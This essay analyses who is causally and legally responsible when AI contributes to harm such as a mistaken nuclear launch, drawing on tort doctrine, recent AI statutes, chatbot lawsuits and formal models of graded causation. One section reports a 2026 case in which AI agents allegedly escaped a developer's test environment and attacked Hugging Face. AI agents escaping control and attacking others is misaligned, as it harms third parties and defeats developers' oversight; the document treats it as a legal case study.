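A bank pays a night guard to keep burglars out. If he goes home early and burglars empty the vault, he can hardly excuse himself by saying that they chose freely to break in, because the bank hired him to stop people who would make that choice. Many lawyers generalise from such examples that an earlier party remains responsible if the later choice was the danger that made the earlier conduct wrong. On this view, a company whose careless work on a warning system led a president to launch could be responsible for the war along with the president.

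Hart and Honoré could agree that the guard is responsible, but as an exception to their principle that a free and informed act ends earlier responsibility. The argument for making the exception the rule is that many duties require guarding against other people's choices. Gun dealers must check their customers, and prisons must hold their prisoners. If a free choice always ended earlier responsibility, nobody could enforce these duties when someone made the choice they were meant to prevent. On this view, the burglars are still responsible for the loss, and the guard is responsible too.

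The argument suits military AI well in one respect, because engineers build a warning system so that leaders will act on its reports. A leader who retaliates after a false report is using the system as its makers intended, so they cannot say they had no reason to expect the retaliation.

### Factual cause and scope of liability

Courts in Britain and the United States usually decide causation in two stages. The first is factual cause, where the claimant normally has to show that the defendant's conduct was probably a but-for cause of the harm. The court then decides which but-for causes should carry legal responsibility, a stage lawyers call "proximate cause", "remoteness" or "scope of liability".

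The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* gives the fullest modern statement of how to decide the second stage. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, published the relevant volume in 2010. The Restatement does not bind courts, but many of them follow it. Under the scope-of-risk rule in section 29, people who act wrongfully are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. In the standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The toe would not have been broken if the hunter had kept the gun. But he is not liable for the injury, because the risk that made his conduct careless was that the child might shoot someone, not that the child might drop the gun.

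Under section 19, conduct can lack reasonable care because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct. Section 34 covers cases in which an independent act or a force of nature also helped to cause the harm. It repeats the limit in section 29 and adds no special rule for human choices. If the child had fired the gun on purpose, the hunter would still be liable, because he should have worried about a child pulling the trigger.

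Under section 34, therefore, how free or informed the later person was can matter only indirectly. We have less reason to expect a stranger to commit a crime than to make a mistake, so failing to plan for the crime is less often careless.

### The boys on Brownsea Island

The English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) illustrates these sections, although it predates them. In September 1962, three officers took ten boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, to Brownsea Island. Seven of the boys slipped away at night, boarded a yacht and ran it into another moored nearby, then boarded the second yacht and damaged it further. Five of the seven had escaped from custody before. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers, alleging that the officers had gone to bed and left the boys unsupervised.

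The House of Lords had to decide, assuming those facts, whether the Home Office could be liable. It held by four to one that it could, even though the boys had acted deliberately and without permission. The officers' conduct was a factual cause because the boys would not have taken the boat if the officers had kept watch. The conduct was careless (section 19) because boys with a record of escaping might escape again. They would need a boat to get off a small island, so damage to nearby boats was among the risks that made the officers careless (sections 29 and 34).

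The same reasoning limits the liability. Lord Diplock, one of the majority, confined the duty to people whose property was near the place of escape and likely to be stolen or damaged as the boys got away. If one of them had reached London and burgled a house a month later, the owner would have had no claim, even though the burglary would not have happened without the officers' carelessness.

Lord Reid, also in the majority, thought that an intervening human act would break the chain of causation unless it was "something very likely to happen". A mere foreseeable possibility was not enough. This condition matters a great deal for nuclear war, and the Restatement does not include it. Under the Restatement, whether conduct is careless depends on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of preventing it, so a remote possibility can be enough if the harm would be terrible.

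Suppose that an extra check on a warning system would cost $50 million and reduce the chance of a mistaken launch over the system's life by one in a million. If such a launch would kill 50 million people, the check would save 50 lives on average. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US agencies use in judging safety rules, that is worth $500 million. Leaving out the check would therefore be careless because of the risk of a mistaken launch, yet the launch would not be "very likely", as Lord Reid's test requires. A lawyer might try to meet the test by measuring the chance from the false alarm, since a leader who receives one may well be likely to launch, but the carelessness came earlier, when the chance was tiny. The Restatement seems better on this point, because a threshold of high likelihood would release people from responsibility for rare disasters, which safety engineers spend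 much of their time trying to prevent.

### Somebody has to be careless

The scope-of-risk rule applies only if someone has acted wrongfully. A chain of foreseeable events from an invention to a war is not enough, because the inventor may have had no reason to act differently. AI cannot itself be the wrongdoer, since it is not a legal person. On this view, the question of whether AI caused the war must therefore be replaced by the question of which developer, military or government was careless with AI.

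Several parties may be responsible at once. A developer might know that a model fails when a sensor overheats and not tell anyone. A military might install the model as a second source of warning without noticing that it uses the same satellite as the first. A government might buy a system that works well when officers have an hour to check its reports, then give them five minutes. Courts can divide liability among careless parties, and each party may have been careless in a way the others should have anticipated.

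Carelessness is harder to define. The official promises of human control do not specify how to test a warning model or how reliable it must be, so a court would have to work out a standard from engineering practice and expert evidence. Legislators have recently begun to write standards for the largest AI developers, and they had to decide how to treat human intermediaries.

### The intervening human actor in New York and California

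New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025. According to Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the bill prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by a developer's model. The harm had to come about through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human intervention.

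The bill then dealt with harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm would not count as the result of the developer's activities unless it met three conditions:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about.
- The human actor's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

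This clause started from a position like Hart and Honoré's, that a human act ends the developer's responsibility, but made an exception for foreseeable acts. Two of the exception's tests were reasonable, since American courts commonly ask whether conduct was a substantial factor in a harm, and a developer who could not reasonably have prevented the harm was hardly careless. The exception was narrow because it also required a "probable consequence", which is close to Lord Reid's "very likely". A nuclear launch is not the probable consequence of releasing a model, so the June text excluded almost any use of nuclear weapons that a person had ordered, even though it explicitly covered their use.

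Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that replaced this definition. According to the later version of Gluck's comparison, the wording on substantial factors and probable consequences is gone, and New York now defines catastrophic risk exactly as California does in SB 53, signed three months earlier. The amendments brought most of the act into line with California's, and the clause was removed along with the definition that contained it. Its removal therefore does not mean that New York considered the intervening actor and decided that human choices do not matter. Ordinary negligence law, including its rules on intervening acts, is unchanged.

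The codified California text, as printed by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law does not define "materially contribute", but in ordinary usage a contribution can be material without being the main or last cause, so a later human decision does not rule out a material contribution.

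The incident must also involve the model doing one of three listed things, and here a human decision does make a difference. One is committing a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which rules out a launch that a president considered and ordered. Another is escaping the control of its developer or user, which does not happen in the Fear, Information or Time case. That leaves "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear weapon. A model that helped staff to plan a strike could fit that description. A model that wrongly reported incoming missiles probably would not, because it would have given the president a reason to release a weapon but no help in releasing it. The New York bill of June 2025 had broader wording, covering the "use" of a nuclear weapon.

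Many military systems would fall outside the law anyway. A frontier model is one trained on broad data for general purposes, using more than 10^26 computing operations. Software that only sorts radar tracks is not general-purpose and takes far less computation to train. A military could connect a frontier model to such software, but the law excludes harm to which the frontier model did not materially contribute.

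The law also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", since the Constitution does not let a state regulate how the United States runs its armed forces. If a president lawfully orders a launch after taking advice from a frontier model, the risk of that launch is not a catastrophic risk under either state's law, however much the model contributed. Much would depend on what counts as lawful. The president has the authority to give the order, but an order to attack a country that had done nothing might still violate the law of armed conflict, and lawyers would disagree about whether an honest mistake made it lawful. The exclusion does not cover a launch by a foreign leader, so an American developer may, oddly, have to plan for its model's part in another country's launch but not for its part in a lawful American one.

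Neither law makes developers pay the victims of a catastrophe. Their definitions determine which dangers developers must assess, write plans for and report. State attorneys general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, or $3 million for repeated violations in New York. So the laws are better evidence of which dangers legislators expect a careful developer to foresee than of who would be liable for a war.

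### Suits over a person's own act

No court has ruled on AI's part in a war. The closest disputes involving a human choice are those in which families of people who killed themselves have sued chatbot companies. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for defendants, such as jails and hospitals, that had a duty to prevent it. The House of Lords explained this kind of exception in the English case *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999). Police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk but failed to take precautions, and he hanged himself in his cell. A doctor had found no mental illness. The Lords held that even a deliberate act by a man of sound mind did not break the chain when the police had a duty to guard against that act. But they halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death.

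*Garcia v Character Technologies* raised the issue, among others, of whether a chatbot company has a comparable duty. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been using the company's chatbots, died by suicide. According to Tech Justice Law, an organisation that brings such suits, her complaint called his death the predictable result of how the defendants had designed and marketed the product. In May 2025 the federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She wrote that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the chatbot, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

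That is the language of the scope-of-risk rule, but at this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. The ruling allowed Garcia's theory to go forward, but she still had to prove it. She never had to do so because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give claimants false hope.

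*Raine v OpenAI* is still pending. Adam Raine died at 16, and his parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI replies that Raine had shown signs of being at risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The history of risk bears mainly on factual cause, since it suggests that he might have died anyway. OpenAI also says that Raine's own misuse of the product caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). That argument concerns the second stage, and under section 34 it succeeds only if such misuse was not among the dangers that a careful developer would have guarded against.

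Early in 2026 the court had not decided duty, defect or causation, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. An order of 3 February in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped Raine's case with others to be handled together in San Francisco. There were 12 cases at first, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and four of them alleged a breach of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That claim avoids the problem of the intervening choice, because under such a law influencing the choice is itself the wrong. By December there were 33 suits, and the parties were disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's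 Suicide* (2026). If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the stricter rules for defective products don't apply.

In these cases the person who chose was also the person who died. A leader who launches kills other people, so a closer comparison is a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her claim, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The maker of a nuclear warning system would find it harder to argue that it could not have known, because its customer's possible response to a warning is public knowledge.

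### When the intermediaries are AI agents

In California's suit against OpenAI, no human choice came between the company's conduct and the harm. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped OpenAI's test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly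 disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first argument can also count against OpenAI, because a problem known to the whole industry is foreseeable. But a company that took the same precautions as its competitors has some evidence that it was not careless.

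The agents' behaviour was complicated and nobody at OpenAI ordered it, but it would be strange to treat it as a free act that ended the company's responsibility. No one could sue or punish the agents instead. The case is therefore easier for the state than a suit over a war would be, and it may show little about human intermediaries. It may also show little about causation, because the state does not claim damages for what happened to Hugging Face. The state is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, and seeks court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged practices.

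### Foreseeable to whom, and when

Critics of the rule say that nearly everything looks foreseeable once it has happened, and psychologists have good evidence for this. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) gave participants the same facts about a city's precautions against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged before any flood thought the city should take a further precaution. More than half of those who were told that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not having taken it. The effect would surely be stronger after a nuclear war.

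A claimant can also make an event foreseeable by describing it vaguely. Anyone could foresee that a leader may make a mistake in a crisis, but nobody could foresee that a fused display would count one faulty satellite twice on a night when the defence minister was travelling. The Restatement has no formula for choosing between such descriptions and leaves much to juries.

The best reply is that the scope-of-risk rule depends on reasons for being careful that existed before the event. Investigators can find those reasons in test reports, engineers' warnings and the minutes of the meeting where somebody decided to skip a check. If the engineers wanted the check because the software might count one satellite twice, then a false alarm from double counting is within the risk, whoever was travelling. The California complaint cites earlier escapes as evidence of this kind. Some hindsight remains,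 though, because a jury that knows about the war may also be too quick to decide that skipping the check was careless.

A more practical objection is that no court would ever hear a case about a nuclear war. The closest precedent, *Koohi v United States* (1992), supports this. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Families of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court accepted that judges could consider the subject, but dismissed the claims because the government keeps its immunity for combat in wartime and the companies shared that protection. Contractors have a further defence under *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988) if they built equipment to precise government specifications and warned of the dangers they knew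 about. Even if a company lost such a case, it could not pay for the damage from a nuclear war.

These problems are a strong objection to relying on lawsuits to make military AI safe, but they do little to undermine the rule as an account of responsibility. Immunity prevents a court from ordering payment whether or not anyone was careless. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the airliner, and in 1996 the two governments settled, with $61.8 million for the victims' families, though the United States did not admit liability. Officials can also apply section 19 without a court, before anything happens. For example, a procurement office can ask which human mistakes a warning system is likely to cause and who has the job of preventing each one.

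### Who was careless in the three cases

The Information case fits the rule best. The main reason to take care with a warning system is that a leader might retaliate against an attack that is not happening. If the developer skipped a test that would have revealed the fault, it remains responsible, however freely the leader gave the order. The two officers' failure to notice the fault does not change this, since a careful designer would expect busy officers to trust a confident report.

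The briefing may also have been careless. The leader heard, truthfully, that the system had never raised a false alarm. Suppose it had been running for 1,000 nights. A system that gives a false alarm on 0.3% of nights has about a 5% chance of running that long without one, so the clean record does not rule out a rate that high. At that rate, and with the earlier figures of a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack on a night of crisis and a 99% chance of detecting it, a warning would be only about 25% likely to be real. Someone whose job was to explain the system's reliability should have told the leader this.

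Under section 29, a careless developer is responsible only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Suppose instead that the developer's only fault was poor protection of its files, which let a spy copy them, and that the false alarm came from a defect no reasonable test would have found. The developer was careless and its system started the war, but the risk that made it careless was theft, so it would not be responsible for the war.

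In the Fear case, the party most likely to have been careless, apart from the leader who struck, is the rival government. A preventive attack on its computing centres was foreseeable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had predicted in print that states would attack a rival's AI project, though they had sabotage and conventional strikes in mind. But foreseeing that other people will respond with violence does not usually make conduct wrongful. In *Beatty v Gillbanks* (1882), an English court refused to treat Salvation Army marchers as an unlawful assembly merely because they knew that a hostile mob would attack them. An ability to disable another country's nuclear forces within a year is much more threatening than a march, and a government that sought it in secret, or refused an inspection scheme that could have reassured its neighbour, might well have been reckless. If the government had peaceful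 reasons for the project and did everything short of stopping to reassure its neighbour, it is much less clear that it was reckless. If nobody was careless except the leader who struck, then on this view none of the war is attributable to AI, even though it would not have happened without the rival's AI project.

On this view, unlike Hart and Honoré's, the leader who fired the glide weapons in the Time case is responsible for more than the damage to the airfield. During a crisis, he sent weapons that could have been nuclear towards a country whose missiles were vulnerable. The obvious danger was that its leader would launch before she could find out whether they were nuclear. Governments have long known about this danger. When the Bush administration asked in 2006 for money to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, Congress refused most of it, partly for fear that Russia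 would mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

His decision to fire does not automatically excuse the people who commissioned the AI guidance either, since armed forces buy missiles for leaders to use in a conflict. They were careless if they asked for a weapon that would escape detection until late in its flight without considering what the other side might take it for. The company that built the guidance to their specification has a better defence, particularly if it pointed out the problem. Her government may share the blame, because it kept most of its missiles in silos, where she could save them only by launching within six minutes.

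## The view that distant causes count by degree

On both views above, AI's developers are either responsible for a war or not, and a small change in the facts can reverse the verdict. If the leader in the Information case had known a little more about the system's weaknesses, his order might have counted as an informed act, and Hart and Honoré would then have attributed the whole war to him. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that causation comes in degrees. On this view, AI and the leader can both be causes of the same war, one to a greater degree than the other.

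This view has considerable merit. In the Information case, the war would not have happened without both a false report and an order to launch, so "the leader caused the war" and "AI caused the war" can both be true. Calling both but-for causes doesn't help much, because the invention of the rocket is one too, and after a disaster people generally want to know which causes mattered most. A ranking can put the leader first and still give officials a reason to repair the warning system.

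### Writing causes as equations

In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), the computer scientist Halpern and the philosopher Hitchcock expressed this idea mathematically. They study the *actual cause*, a cause of one particular event that happened, as opposed to a general tendency. They describe an event with variables that equal 1 if something happens and 0 if it does not. A *structural equation* gives the value of one variable in terms of others.

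Suppose that lightning strikes a forest (L = 1), an arsonist drops a match (M = 1) and the forest burns (F = 1). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is F = min(L, M), the smaller of the two values. If either is enough, it is F = max(L, M), the larger. The equation works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program. The values on the right determine the value on the left, so a fire that began at a campsite would not make lightning strike.

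To find out what would have happened without the match, one sets M to 0 and works out the rest. In the wet forest there is then no fire, so the match is a but-for cause, and by the same test so is the lightning. In the dry forest either one would burn the trees without the other, so neither is a but-for cause, yet concluding that nothing caused the fire would be absurd.

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, solved this problem by testing for dependence in altered circumstances. Under their definition, a factor is an actual cause if it meets three conditions. First, the factor and the outcome both happened. Second, the other variables can be reset so that the outcome depends on the factor, provided that the outcome still occurs while the factor stays in place. Third, the factor contains nothing superfluous, such as the arsonist's sneezing while he dropped the match. If lightning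 had not struck the dry forest, the match alone would still have burned the trees, and without the match they would have stood. The match is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning.

### Ranking causes by what is normal

This definition counts too many things as causes, such as oxygen for every forest fire. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore also rank possible situations from more to less normal, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen according to morality, law, company policy or the way a machine is meant to work.

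Each actual cause has at least one comparison world, a situation in which that cause is different and the outcome does not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock count a factor as a cause only if it has a comparison world at least as normal as what really happened, and they treat the factor with the most normal comparison world as the best cause. When a dropped match starts a fire, people name the match rather than the oxygen because a world in which nobody drops a match is ordinary and a world without oxygen is very strange. If the fire broke out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, they would be willing to name the oxygen.

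The experiment with the professor and the assistant who both took pens fits this account. In a later version, reported by Halpern and Hitchcock, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2010) had people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each person caused the problem. When only assistants were allowed to take pens, the average rating was 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When both were allowed to, the averages were 3.0 and 3.53. The assistant's rating rose by about one point although the assistant had done nothing different. People seem to judge causes partly by comparison, so a leader may look like less of a cause just because the software involved looks like more of one.

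### Anne, Bob and the petrol

Halpern and Hitchcock test their account on an example from Hart and Honoré. Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Lawyers treat Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. The model has six variables:

- AN: Anne is negligent.
- AS: Anne spills the petrol.
- BC: Bob is careless and does not notice the petrol.
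- BM: Bob is malicious.
- BT: Bob throws a cigarette.
- F: there is a fire.

Anne spills the petrol if she is negligent: AS = AN. Bob throws his cigarette if he is careless, if he is malicious, or if Anne has not spilled the petrol: BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS). The fire needs both the petrol and the cigarette: F = min(AS, BT).

Anne's negligence and Bob's state of mind are actual causes in both versions of the story. Halpern and Hitchcock rank these causes using the law's scale of guilt, which runs from reasonable conduct through negligence and recklessness to intended harm. They treat guiltier states of mind as less normal, so Bob's failure to notice the petrol ranks as the most normal of the three, followed by Anne's negligence and then Bob's malice.

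When Bob is careless, Anne's comparison world is one where she is careful and the only fault left is Bob's inattention. In Bob's comparison world, he notices the petrol and the only fault left is Anne's negligence. Anne's world is more normal, so her negligence is the better cause. When Bob is malicious, Anne's comparison world still contains a man who wants to start a fire, while Bob's contains only a spill. Bob's world is now more normal, so his malice is the better cause. Anne did the same thing in both cases, but she ranks lower in the second because correcting her conduct would leave something worse in place.

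The result for the malicious Bob is more secure than the result for the careless Bob. Someone who throws a cigarette into petrol without looking is arguably as negligent as the person who spilled it, and if the two faults are equally normal, Anne and the careless Bob are causes to the same degree. The model also differs slightly from the law, because in the model Anne is still a cause of the malicious fire, though a lesser one.

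### A false warning in place of the petrol

The same method works for a launch. A developer's carelessness (D) causes an AI system to give a false warning (W). The leader either trusts the warning (T) or wants a war and is looking for a pretext (P). He orders a launch (O) if there is a warning and either T or P is true, so W = D and O = min(W, max(T, P)). War follows from the order.

| | Leader honestly misled | Leader using a pretext |
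|---|---|---|
| Fault left if the developer had been careful | A leader who believes a system with a clean record | A leader who wants an excuse for nuclear war |
| Fault left if the leader had been different | A careless developer | A careless developer |
| More normal comparison world | The one with a careful developer | The one with a different leader |
| Better cause | The developer's carelessness | The leader's wish for war |

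The developer's carelessness is a cause in both columns. It would stop being a cause only if the second leader had been ready to launch without any warning.

The ranking also applies when nobody was careless. A warning system should not report missiles that do not exist. If one does, the fault is abnormal even if every engineer took reasonable care, and it can still outrank the leader's trust in the system as a cause of the war. On the scope-of-risk view, none of such a war would be attributable to AI. Separating the cause of a war from the blame for it removes this difficulty.

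### How a cause weakens along a chain

An engineer's mistake may come many steps before a launch, and it might count for less as a result. Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this idea with the Irish case *Regina v Faulkner* (1877). As they tell it, a lit match on a ship set fire to a cask of rum. The ship burned, its insurer, Lloyd's, lost a great deal of money, and an insurance executive ruined by the loss killed himself. His widow sued, and the court ruled that lighting the match was not a legal cause of his death. They add that Michael Moore uses such cases to support his view that causation fades gradually.

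In Halpern and Hitchcock's model, the match led to the suicide only because of four other conditions, each of which they treat as atypical: rum was nearby, more flammable material was near the rum, Lloyd's had insured the ship, and the executive was mentally unstable. In the comparison world for the match, nobody lights it but those four conditions remain. In the comparison world for Lloyd's loss, everything can be typical except the executive's state of mind. The second world is much more normal, so the loss is a better cause of the suicide than the match. The match is still a cause to some degree, because a world without it is slightly more normal than the actual one.

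A cause weakens when it needs unusual circumstances to produce its effect, not simply because it is distant. If officers routinely pass on confident reports, and the state's plans call for launching on warning, a programmer's error can pass through a dozen offices and remain nearly as strong a cause of the launch. Moore treats this weakening as a fact of nature, while Halpern and Hitchcock attribute it to what people regard as normal.

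The method also gives more weight to the last link in a chain. Once the leader has given the order and the crews obey, war follows however the order came about. The comparison world for the order can therefore be a normal one, with no careless developer, no false warning and no launch. So the order ranks above the software fault as a cause of the war, even when the leader was honestly misled. The table instead compares the developer's carelessness with the leader's state of mind. One can consistently name the order as the main cause of the war and the fault as the main reason for the order.

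### How easily the link would have failed

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, measured the strength of a causal link by how easily it would have broken, and called a link *sensitive* if slightly different circumstances would have broken it. Woodward, a philosopher of science, took the idea from David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that gets one candidate a job. Other candidates go to other cities, and people meet, marry and have children who would not otherwise have existed and who eventually die. Those deaths depend on the letter, but many small changes would have diverted the chain of events. The link between a shot through the heart at close range and the victim's death is much less sensitive, because the shot would kill in almost any circumstances.

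The but-for test is about what would have happened without the cause. Woodward thinks that people care more about whether the effect would still have followed, with the cause in place, if other things had been a little different. Without the letter, those particular people would almost certainly never have lived, but small changes in other things could easily have prevented their births even with the letter. Similarly, a war might have been impossible without a false warning, yet the warning might have led to war only under one president, on one night.

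Woodward gives little weight to far-fetched changes and a lot to changes in what people decide. In an example he takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a pilot called Billy shoots down an enemy who would have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. The bombing depended on Billy, but many people hesitate to say he caused it, since Suzy could have changed her mind and the enemy could have turned back. Halpern and Pearl suggested that people would hesitate less if preprogrammed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy. Woodward thinks this is probably right, although he cites no experiment.

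This supports giving a leader's decision special importance, but only up to a point. A causal link that runs through a leader is usually sensitive because leaders can refuse to act. But if a president would act on any high-confidence warning, much as the drone follows its program, a false warning would lead to war almost as dependably as pulling a trigger fires a bullet. Earlier crises offer some evidence of how dependable the link from warning to war is.

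Halpern and Hitchcock say their account can take Woodward's point into consideration, but the two measures can still disagree. Suppose a cautious candidate and a hawkish one had equal chances at the last election, the hawk won, and only the hawk would have launched. A hawk in office is not abnormal, so the causal link to the war does not weaken by Halpern and Hitchcock's measure. By Woodward's measure the link is sensitive, because the cautious candidate could easily have won, and then there would have been no launch. Woodward's measure seems more useful for preventing a war. He connects insensitive causes with control, and compares a poison that kills almost anybody with one that kills only people in a special condition. Similarly, a software fault that would push nearly any leader into war is more dangerous than one that would push only a particular leader into it.

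### Chains that break the connection

Hitchcock (2001) argues in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. So even if AI caused a certain decision and that decision caused a war, it would not follow that AI caused the war. In one of his examples, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses his detonator with his left hand, and the bomb goes off. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing with his left hand caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. It changed which hand he used, and the bomb would have gone off with either.

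Similarly, a leader might have already decided on a strike when a planning system persuades them to launch from submarines instead of silos. The system caused the submarine launch and the submarine launch caused the war, but the system did not cause the war. Some military AI may well have a large effect on how a war is fought and none on whether it happens.

Hitchcock also describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but the boulder did not save his life, because without it he would have been in no danger. Suppose a deepfake of an attack frightens two leaders into using a hotline, and their call prevents a war. By the same reasoning, the deepfake did not prevent the war if it created the danger of one.

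Conversely, an event can cause an outcome that did not depend on it. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, but the trainee's shot killed him. Hitchcock explains this by looking for an *active route* between cause and effect. He keeps events on any other route as they actually were and checks whether the effect then depends on the cause. The supervisor did not in fact fire. If we keep that fixed and remove the trainee's shot, the victim lives, so the route is active. The dog bite's only route to the explosion is not active, because changing the bite makes no difference to the explosion.

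An AI warning can be an actual cause of a war that would have happened without it. For example, a leader might launch because software reported missiles, when a radar officer would otherwise have misread the same signals a minute later and the leader would have launched on that report instead.

Hitchcock's method still leaves room for judgement about which variables to include. Adding a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head creates an active route, but only if one imagines that the boulder got there without falling. Hitchcock leaves the variable out because he considers that possibility too remote to take seriously.

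### Responsibility and blame as numbers

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an actual cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

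Suppose that three independent systems all report an attack, and any one report would have persuaded the leader. Two of the reports would have to be removed before the launch depended on the third, so k is 2 and each system has a degree of 1/3. If the leader would have acted only on two or more reports, each system's degree is 1/2, and if the leader needed all three, it is 1. The degrees add up to 1, 1.5 and 3 in the three cases, so a degree of 1/3 does not mean a third of the responsibility for the war. Halpern (2014) remarks in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that these numbers do not behave like probabilities at all.

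If the three systems share one faulty satellite, each report still has a degree of 1/3, but the satellite's fault has a degree of 1, because without it none of the three would have sent a report. That result is useful to an investigator, but the measure is much less useful for comparing AI with the leader, because it reflects how many substitutes a cause had rather than how important it was. In the Information case, the launch depended on both the report and the order as things stood, so both have a degree of 1, as does the invention of the rocket.

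*Degree of blame* takes account of what the agent knew. It is the action's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen who don't know which one of them has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

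In the Information case, the leader's responsibility for starting the war would be 0 if the attack was real, because the war had already begun, and 1 if the warning was false. His degree of blame for starting a war is therefore the probability, when he gave the order, that the warning was false. If he was 99% sure of the report, that probability is 0.01. On the figures used earlier, it would be about 0.5 if the system's false-alarm rate was 0.1%, and about 0.75 if the rate was 0.3%.

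The leader's degree of blame depends on whether we use what he believed or what he should have believed. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous to patients with high blood pressure. Judged by his own beliefs, the doctor's blame for a patient's death is 0, but a lawyer may argue that he should have known the literature and tested the patient. In the leader's case, whoever briefed him on the system's clean record may be at fault for much of the gap between 0.01 and 0.75.

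Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that Harry Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say a moral verdict on his decision would also require looking at what else he could have done. Their measure ignores the size of the harm too. An engineer who left out the $50 million check discussed earlier, knowing that this added a one-in-a-million chance of war, would be careless but would have a degree of blame of only about one in a million.

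### When relying on AI becomes normal

A ranking that depends on what is normal can change even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose that in twenty years every nuclear-armed state uses AI to interpret its radar data. Such software would then be as normal in a command centre as oxygen is in a forest, and the decision to use it would no longer count as a cause of a war, even though leaders would depend on AI more than ever.

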